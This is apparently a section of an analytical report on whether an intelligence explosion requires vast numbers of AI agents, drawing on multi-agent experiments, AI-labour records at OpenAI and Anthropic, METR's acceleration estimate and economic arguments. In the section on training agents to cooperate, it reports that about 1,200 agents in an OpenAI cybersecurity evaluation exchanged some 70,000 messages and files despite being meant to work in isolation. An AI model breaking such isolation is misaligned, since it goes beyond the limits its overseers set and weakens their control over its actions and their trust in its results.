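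Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Here the agents depended on one another's code, and as the groups grew, a smaller share of their proposed changes was accepted. The drop was steepest for the oldest models. In the 80-agent groups, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and most were never accepted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely editing other agents' files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

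All the games were bad. They ran too fast for people and had baffling interfaces. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, so better coordination didn't produce a good result on a task that needed a sense of what players enjoy.

The coding company Cursor had more success by changing the system around its agents. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a test in which an old and a new version of the system had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Planner agents divided up the work and worker agents wrote the code, without access to the original program or its tests. Using the same models, the new system passed 73 to 85 per cent of a hidden test suite after four hours, while the old one passed 11 to 77 per cent. Every run of the new system eventually passed the whole suite.

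The worst of the old runs shows how a large group can go wrong. Cursor stopped it in less than two hours. By then its agents had saved 68,000 sets of changes, about 70 times the new system's pace, mostly because they kept undoing or colliding with one another's work. They ran into more than 70,000 conflicts, and planners who didn't know about each other built three separate versions of the same component. This run would have seemed more productive than the new system's if measured only by activity.

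Cursor's engineers fixed these problems by telling planners to make sure that no two parts of the project settled the same design question, and by building a system for storing changes that could keep up with hundreds of agents. An uninvolved agent now resolves conflicts, and agents record their decisions in shared documents. These fixes are examples of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, and they suggest that the returns to adding agents depend partly on tools and rules that people can improve.

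The cheapest run cost $1,339 and the most expensive $10,565, with similar results. In the cheapest, Opus 4.8 did the planning and a less expensive model did the rest for $411. In the most expensive, GPT-5.5 did both, and the work other than planning cost $9,373. This supports the idea that a few capable agents can direct many cheaper ones. But the manual already specified what the program should do, and most research has no such specification.

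### 936 AI scientists

*A Society of AI Scientists* describes the broadest test of a large group of agents doing AI research. Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors published the preprint on 19 November 2026, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a paper server and a chat system, and produced 936 studies. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, explains that people supplied hardware, budgets and research topics but weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

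In some ways, the agents reported their work carefully. According to Maier, about a third of the agents in the first laboratory (20 of 62) openly corrected a claim they had made before the study came out. Agents reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6 per cent of all studies, a sign that they weren't hiding failures. When other agents recomputed headline findings from the stored data, every finding they tested held up.

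The agents were worse at interpreting results. In 68 per cent of 552 summaries of studies that found no effect, they treated a statistically non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries, and in one set of charts, thousands of rate-limit errors were presented as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

AI agents reviewed papers cheaply, but their reviews were reliable only when the criticisms were tested by running code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Reviewers who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 deliberately broken drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When an editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion. A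 large AI workforce could therefore review its own papers for very little money, but would still need computing power to find out which ones were right.

The agents introduced few new methods. Maier reports a comparison of 125 agent studies of continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 human papers on the same subject:

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
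| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, while nobody had filtered the agent studies that way. The agents also worked in a community that gave negative results as much credit as positive ones. Still, selection probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

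In a second comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints with authorship hidden. The agent studies scored about two points higher out of ten for rigour, while the human preprints scored 0.39 points higher for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) also describes the agents' work as more rigorous and much less original. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not score significantly differently from the human ones. The scores may also be unreliable, because all 21 AI judges that the study tested on the text alone failed a basic check using scrambled words.

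The most important finding for an intelligence explosion may be that the agents built little on one another's work. Citation chains were no longer than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader and explored less. If 936 researchers mostly start from the same place, they produce many papers but little cumulative progress.

### About 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem

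In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that they can, along with a version that a computer can check.

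A smaller group of nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. This took about 50 hours, or roughly 600 agent-workdays. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The group that succeeded had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and it reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had run throughout, this would be 110,000 agent-workdays.

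The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one day of a researcher's work, so this equals 260,000 days of research, or about 1,000 working years. Company executives said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

People steered the agents a lot. They chose the problem, partly because they had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They assigned some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they can break down. Later they told groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them on to the others. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through. Quanta Magazine's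 *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The result shows that 10,000 agents can work on one hard problem without interfering with each other so much that they fail, but not that the problem needed that many. OpenAI reported no comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents running the same model and starting from the same Euler result, so the model, the hints or the number of agents could have made the difference.

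Other groups of agents have made mathematical discoveries with less direction. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents from several model families that chose their own approaches and built a shared literature without a central coordinator. They obtained new results on five problems, including a better lower bound for one posed by Paul Erdős. They also wrote theorems that explained why their constructions worked.

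| Experiment | Agents | Time or cost | Result | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karpathy, nanochat | 1 | about 2 days | 11% less training time, including on a larger model | wrote the program, chose the measure |
| Wen and colleagues, learning from weak labels | 9 | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | 0.97, against 0.23 for people; no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | chose the problem, score and starting directions |
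| Anthropic, security flaws | 45 | 27 million tokens | 266 flaws | chose the programs |
| Anthropic, fantasy game | 10 to 80 | 12 hours | poor games | wrote the instructions |
| Lin, SQLite | hundreds at a time | $1,339 to $10,565 | all hidden tests passed eventually | designed the system, supplied the manual |
| Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, AI research | 936 | 12 weeks | 936 studies, few new methods | supplied topics, budgets and hardware |
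| OpenAI, Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | solved | chose the problem |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours, millions of dollars | solved | chose the problem, steered the groups, shared ideas between them |

### Do more agents solve harder problems, or the same problems sooner?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running agents in parallel mostly helps by finishing many tasks faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as more agents are added and may stop altogether. He therefore thinks even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the pattern could change.

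His charts compare the gains seen in experiments with the gains that models of an intelligence explosion assume. One covers up to 100 agents and the other extends the curves to a billion. Each curve is measured in units of its own gain from one to ten agents. The billion-agent chart is mostly untested, since the largest group described here had about 10,000 agents, and its results depend on the shape of the curve. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, a billion agents gain nine units. If gains instead follow the growth model with λ = 0.5, they gain about 14,600. Both curves start with the same one-unit gain, so they are hard to distinguish in experiments with a few agents.

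Toby Ord has compared groups of agents with single agents by the number of tokens each needs to reach the same performance. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord finds that a four-agent group needs about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent. Each agent in the group writes half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group can finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. This is at the upper end of the range modellers usually assume. Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

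Ord's estimate and Naam's pessimism can both fit the same data. Suppose a single agent gains five percentage points on a difficult test every time it writes ten times as much. If λ is 0.6, using ten times as many agents has the same effect as having one agent write about four times as much, which adds three points. A million agents would then score only 18 points higher than one, even though in the growth model they work about 4,000 times as fast. A flat curve of test scores is therefore poor evidence against the values of λ that modellers use.

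Naam's distinction between speed and ability also matters less than it first seems. An intelligence explosion in the looser sense means that years of progress happen in months, which mostly requires speed. At a λ of 0.5, 10,000 agents work 100 times as fast as one, so a single agent would have needed about a year to do what OpenAI's group did in 88 hours. At 0.7, it would have needed about six years. These figures extrapolate Ord's estimate far beyond the group sizes it is based on, but they show how a gain in speed can determine whether anybody attempts a problem.

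A single agent might also never have finished. At a λ of 0.5, it would have had to write about 1.3 billion tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol's context window holds one million. Ord notes in an online comment that the usual measurements stop before this limit. Beyond it, an agent has to compress its earlier work and probably gains less from each extra token, so a group could do better, although agents in a group can't see all of one another's work either.

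Naam's argument is strongest for problems that a model can't solve however long it works. If a breakthrough in AI research needed an idea that none of the copies would ever have, running a million copies instead of one wouldn't help. He leaves open whether groups of agents can produce such ideas. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that they can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years, so any limit on what they can solve probably isn't very low.

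### Could training make agents work together better?

The main reply to Naam is that most of these groups consisted of models that nobody had trained to work together. Epoch AI made this point in August 2025, when developers usually wrote detailed instructions that fixed each agent's role and sometimes the number of agents. Epoch AI expected companies to instead train models to learn by trial and error when to start more agents, how to divide a task and how to settle conflicts. If so, experiments with older models would underestimate what later groups can do.

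Willison (2026) quotes the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, describing the model's "self-directed agent swarm paradigm". In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he wrongly expected that people would need to organise agents much as managers build a company. By October 2026, models had proved able to learn to organise agents themselves.

Anthropic's tests also show newer models cooperating better. In one test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running other models. Research often depends on agents pooling what they know, because one agent may have the result that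 shows the others are wrong.

Agents can organise themselves even when nobody wants them to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to work in isolation. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), they divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and achieved things that isolated agents probably couldn't have. Experiments that find no benefit from groups may therefore soon be out of date, and companies' assumptions about what their agents will do together may be too.

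Training can't remove every obstacle, because some steps can't start until others have finished. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the project the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those working on similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. Training could make agents more varied, but a developer would have to aim for that.

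*A Society of Researchers* (2026) instead proposes borrowing laboratories, grants, peer review and reputations from human science. It warns that large groups of agents without such institutions duplicate effort and follow one another. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either approach, and a company can use both. In Anthropic's game experiment, newer models did much better than older ones under the same instructions, while Cursor got large gains from a better system with the same models.

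### From checkable tasks to open-ended AI research

The best results all come from tasks with a reliable way to tell success from failure. A computer can verify a proof, a test suite can check a database, and a training run produces a score. With such a check, a group can make thousands of attempts and discard nearly all of them. Anthropic's agents had no such check for whether a game was fun, and 80 of them wrote code for games that nobody would want to play.

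Agents can do more than routine work. The Navier–Stokes proof needed ideas that people had failed to find. The 936 AI scientists, however, introduced few new methods, even though new methods are common in their field. The groups used different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a lack of good ways to check their work may limit agents more than an inability to produce new ideas.

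AI research falls somewhere in between. Much of it consists of improving a measurable number, such as the time needed to train a model to a given standard, and the small-group experiments show that agents are already good at this. But measuring the number takes little compute only on small models, and improvements found there may not carry over to larger ones. Karpathy's improvements still worked when the model grew from 12 layers to 24, but Wen and colleagues' best method failed to help a model that Anthropic sells. A million agents could find many improvements that look promising on small models, but a company would still need compute for experiments to learn which ones work at full size.

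Someone also has to decide which number is worth improving. People did that in nearly all of these experiments, and in the Navier–Stokes effort they kept redirecting the agents as results came in. The small-base argument can still hold, because a few human researchers could set the goals for many agents. But the experiments so far are evidence only about AI labour under human direction, and the returns could be quite different without it.

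Trammell proposes giving the same training problem to larger and larger groups of agents, which would help show how many agents are useful. A fuller test would use the same model at every group size, let the agents choose some of their own goals, and then try their best ideas on a frontier training run. Only a few companies have enough chips for the last step.

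## What do company records show about AI labour and the pace of progress?

Since 2025, the leading AI companies have been adding more and more AI labour to fairly small human research staffs, which is roughly the scenario in the small-base argument. This was not a designed experiment, so there was no similar company without AI agents for comparison, and staff, chips and agents all increased together. But the companies' records are the best available evidence of how AI labour affects frontier research, as opposed to work on small models or mathematical problems.

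### Agent time at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's whole research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure. Until June 2026, AI agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they supplied 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including agents started by other agents. A researcher who kept three agents running through the working day would account for nearly all of it. Tunguz, an investor, compares the figure to paying for a second and third shift, which is a good description because it measures time worked and not what anyone produced.

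By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring training runs also grew, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

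Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths, according to an AI system that OpenAI used to classify the results. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. This measure counts a one-line correction the same as an afternoon of debugging, so it is hard to tell how much human time the agents still needed.

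OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Tokens and experiments

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gives a sceptic's view of self-improving AI. In a comparison attributed to Naam, OpenAI's token use rose 124-fold while its experiments rose only 1.6-fold. OpenAI's written account gives neither number, so the exact multiples are unconfirmed. The contrast may well be real, though, because the account describes rapidly growing use of agents and reports that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

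Even if both numbers are right, they don't show that a 124-fold increase in research labour was nearly useless, because the increase started from almost nothing. If agents' running time grew in proportion to their tokens and ended at 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, it began at 0.025. Total labour, human and AI, then rose fourfold, from 1.025 to 4.1 workdays per human workday. If an agent-workday is worth only a quarter of a human one, total labour rose by about 76 per cent, not much more than the supposed 60 per cent rise in experiments.

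The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress. It doesn't measure whether the experiments became larger or better chosen, and an average per active experimenter leaves out any increase in the number of people running them. But OpenAI had much more compute than in 2025, so it could have run more experiments even without agents.

### Delegated work at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

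Assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, finds in every model considered that the increase in code from coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. The gain depends heavily on how much code contributes to research. If a 1 per cent increase in code raises research output by 0.5 per cent, eight times the code makes output 2.8 times as large. If the effect is 0.25 per cent, output is only 1.7 times as large. Less concise or less useful code would reduce both figures.

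A more informative measure is how much work AI systems finish without close supervision. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the rest more closely or did it themselves. If the 26 per cent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, staff would get about 35 per cent more done in the same time. Any larger gain would have to come from AI help with the remaining work.

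That help may be large. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output in March, when AI was finishing only 1 per cent of the work with so little supervision. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real speed-ups in training, because the starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement.

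Models' ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models seem useful for catching mistakes, but these results are much weaker evidence that they could direct the research.

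### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

None of these figures measures how quickly the company's models are improving. The best attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data.

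METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

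*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public models alone could instead fit an account in which ability jumped once, with Mythos, and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress is running at twice the old pace, it would be running at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

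*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That removes one important alternative explanation, but reasoning models are another. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress for a while, whether people or AI systems invented it. METR's comparison period includes roughly the first year of reasoning models, which probably makes this problem smaller for its estimate, but not negligible.

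Readers can't check METR's reasoning on most of these points. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz reports that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion is the most relevant one to the dispute over experiment compute, but the public can't see the analysis behind it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

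METR's findings deserve some weight because its researchers saw internal data that outside economists have had to guess at, and they were free to publish their main conclusions about risk. But they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A doubling on those tasks could accompany a much smaller improvement in the messier work of research.

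### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

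Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, whose central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

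METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

Anthropic said in its share filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The policy allows this because it treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one. The statement is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic expects, but weaker evidence that AI labour had already doubled the company's pace of progress. Anthropic was also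 not claiming that progress can sustain its own acceleration.

### Why doesn't more agent time bring as much progress?

Progress has never risen in direct proportion to research labour. Several of the growth models use λ = 0.5, which means that the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour. OpenAI's records show 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If each agent-workday were as useful as a human workday, total labour would be 4.1 times as large and progress would be about twice as fast. If each were worth a quarter as much, progress would be about a third faster.

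The figure of a quarter is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to value an average agent-hour at less than a human one. In an earlier Anthropic survey, 27 per cent of the work employees did with Claude's help was work that nobody would otherwise have done. Some work of this kind is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. But people had left most such jobs undone because they had more important work to do. Agent time also includes failed attempts, and an agent that watches a training run overnight may add many hours to the total while doing very little.

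The work left to people also limits the pace of progress, however many agents a company runs. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck once agents were producing large amounts of code, and that its staff had far more new ideas and projects than they could pursue.

Researchers can't use company records to separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more chips, because a company with more chips can run both more agents and more experiments. If chips are scarce, adding agents mostly produces more ideas that have to wait for testing.

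An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent the following week. Use by other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. OpenAI doesn't report how valuable those experiments were, so the company may have had plenty of chips for its best ideas and been using the rest on weaker ones.

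Cotra's calculation, by contrast, suggests a very large contribution from AI. Anthropic's models improve because of better software and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the software, software progress must more than double for overall progress to double. Suppose software used to supply 60 per cent of progress and training compute 40 per cent. To bring the total from 100 to 200 while compute's contribution stays at 40, software's contribution must rise from 60 to 160, or 2.7-fold.

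Software research itself needs both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in which case effective labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress. The table applies this to METR's range, with the same 60 per cent share:

| Overall progress, compared with the old pace | Software progress needed | Effective labour needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
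| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | about 2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | about 3 times |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | about 7 times |
| 3 times | 4.3 times | about 19 times |

Cotra then adjusts for ideas having become harder to find during months of faster progress, and estimates a labour gain of perhaps tenfold. This is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models. The agreement is limited evidence, because METR's range runs from about two to 19 before Cotra's adjustment, and people have often overestimated how much AI helps them. A 12-fold gain would exceed the roughly tenfold gain that the earlier calibration required for self-sustaining acceleration with Claude Opus 4.8, but the requirement rises with each better model.

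This estimate is in some tension with the hours that agents work. In August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If each agent hour were as useful as a human hour, total labour would be seven times that of the human staff alone, just enough to double progress according to the table. Agents that still need supervision are unlikely to be that useful on average. So either progress has less than doubled, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes, or AI helps in a way that hours don't measure.

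The last explanation is probably at least partly right. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to letting every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. If an agent takes ten minutes to find a bug that would have taken its user two days, it saves the user most of two days but adds only ten minutes to the count of agent time. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, however many it hired. At λ = 0.5, matching a tenfold gain in speed would take 100 times as many researchers, or 300,000 people for a technical staff of 3,000.

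### How many AI researchers was that?

The companies' figures allow very rough estimates of how many agents they run. Anthropic had about 5,000 employees in August, so six agent-hours for every human hour would equal 10,000 agents running around the clock. This estimate covers the whole company, so the number doing research was smaller, but it leaves out agents that work without a person in the conversation. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its research organisation. If it had 2,000 members, 3.1 agent-workdays each would equal about 2,100 agents running around the clock.

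If METR is right, Anthropic's progress became much faster with an AI workforce that probably numbered in the thousands or tens of thousands. This is the best evidence so far that a noticeable speed-up doesn't need an enormous population of AI systems, but it applies only to AI systems working with skilled human staff who chose the goals and reviewed the results.

The records also can't show that the companies needed this many agents, because neither company has reported how its progress would change with half as many or ten times as many. OpenAI's heaviest users spend more than ten times as much on agents as its median researcher, but comparing their output wouldn't show whether using more agents makes researchers more productive, because the most productive researchers may already use agents more.

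Self-sustaining acceleration is further from what the records measure. With r = 1.39, it requires AI to supply more than 72 per cent of research labour, or about 2.6 researcher-equivalents for each human researcher. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would be enough only if each were worth at least 83 per cent of a human workday. At Anthropic's ratio of six to one, 43 per cent would be enough. These values are high, though not absurdly so, for agents that need so much steering, and both ratios have been rising. However, if people and agents do different parts of the research, no ratio of hours is sufficient by itself.

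OpenAI's spending figures suggest that AI labour is also more expensive than the largest population estimates assume. If half of its researchers use at least $600 of inference a day, and a tenth use at least $7,000, the average must be at least $940. At 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher, that is about $300 per agent-workday, or 60 times the $5 that Chan and colleagues' 500,000 tokens would cost at GPT-5's price. Customer prices are a poor guide to computing costs, and newer models may have higher prices per token, so the difference in compute could be much smaller. But if AI researchers did need 60 times as much compute, chips estimated to run 20 million of them would run about 330,000, and a tenth of those chips would run 33,000. That would still be enough for a company that needed 7,700 researcher-equivalents, if each agent did at least about a quarter of a person's work.

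## Does an intelligence explosion need AI systems at work across the whole economy?

The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside data, chips that other companies make, and money from customers and investors. If these inputs limit the pace of AI progress, even an excellent AI workforce inside one company couldn't speed it up for long. AI systems would also have to help make the chips, earn the money and gain experience in ordinary jobs, which could take hundreds of millions of them or more.

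### Many small contributions

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the single-system scenario with Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks capability builds up from many small improvements across an economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that living things and industry advance through lots of little things, and that intelligence probably does too, even though academic fields often reduce their subjects to simple principles. Hanson also thinks human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain. But Yudkowsky's threshold argument also predicts that small changes can have enormous effects, so this example doesn't support Hanson's view as much as it seems to.

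If Hanson is right, a company gains little by speeding up only its own research. Suppose it makes 2 of every 100 improvements its products depend on, and the rest of the world makes the other 98. If AI makes the company's research ten times as productive, the company makes 20 improvements in the time it used to make 2. The total rises from 100 to 118, so progress is only 18 per cent faster. If the company made half of the improvements itself, the same speedup would make progress 5.5 times as fast.

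Hanson doesn't rule out an explosion. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's essay, quotes his view that the world economy has grown fairly steadily, doubling about every 15 years, because each innovation is tiny compared with the economy. He expects a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

One project would need an unusual technology to get far ahead of all the others. In a passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson names three properties he considers rare: the technology advances in very large jumps, it improves many abilities at once, and one project keeps it secret for a long time. He puts the chance of the whole scenario well below 1 per cent. But that scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, so the figure isn't an estimate of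 the chance of rapid progress.

Two of the three properties no longer look rare in AI. Language models have improved at a wide range of tasks, and the leading companies keep much of their research secret. It is less clear whether the important advances come in large jumps.

Hanson's argument also depends on where the small improvements come from. If most come from a few rival AI companies, perhaps none of them could pull ahead, but the industry as a whole could still speed up, as in Burtsev's model. That would require AI researchers at several companies, but not AI systems across the whole economy.

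### Were earlier leaps in intelligence social?

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) makes a historical case for large numbers of AI systems, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not better individual brains. Primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

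From this history, they predict that the next intelligence explosion will come from eight billion humans interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

The historical claim plausibly explains how people came to know so much, but the earlier leaps weren't explosions in the sense of compressing years of progress into months. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), Hanson notes that neither language nor writing seems to have changed the growth rate at the time, and suggests that they were important for later growth but not sufficient for it. Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean the appearance of a new social unit of thought, and believe that the next one has already begun.

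Even if the historical claim is right, the prediction doesn't follow. A social process needs several participants, but nothing in this history shows that it needs trillions. Some of their own evidence suggests that a few could be enough. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by simulating a debate between different viewpoints, and that encouraging this debate makes the models more accurate. If one model can supply some of the useful disagreement itself, a research group may need fewer separate agents.

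Having many agents doesn't guarantee that knowledge accumulates, either. The 936 AI scientists built little on one another's work. The social view is therefore a better argument for varied agents and good institutions than for a particular population size.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give a more concrete reason to expect a large and widespread AI population. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will change the world mainly by doing ordinary work, and less by automating research.

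Erdil and Barnett begin with the sources of past growth. American workers' output per hour rose by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Formal research and development, private and public, accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research.

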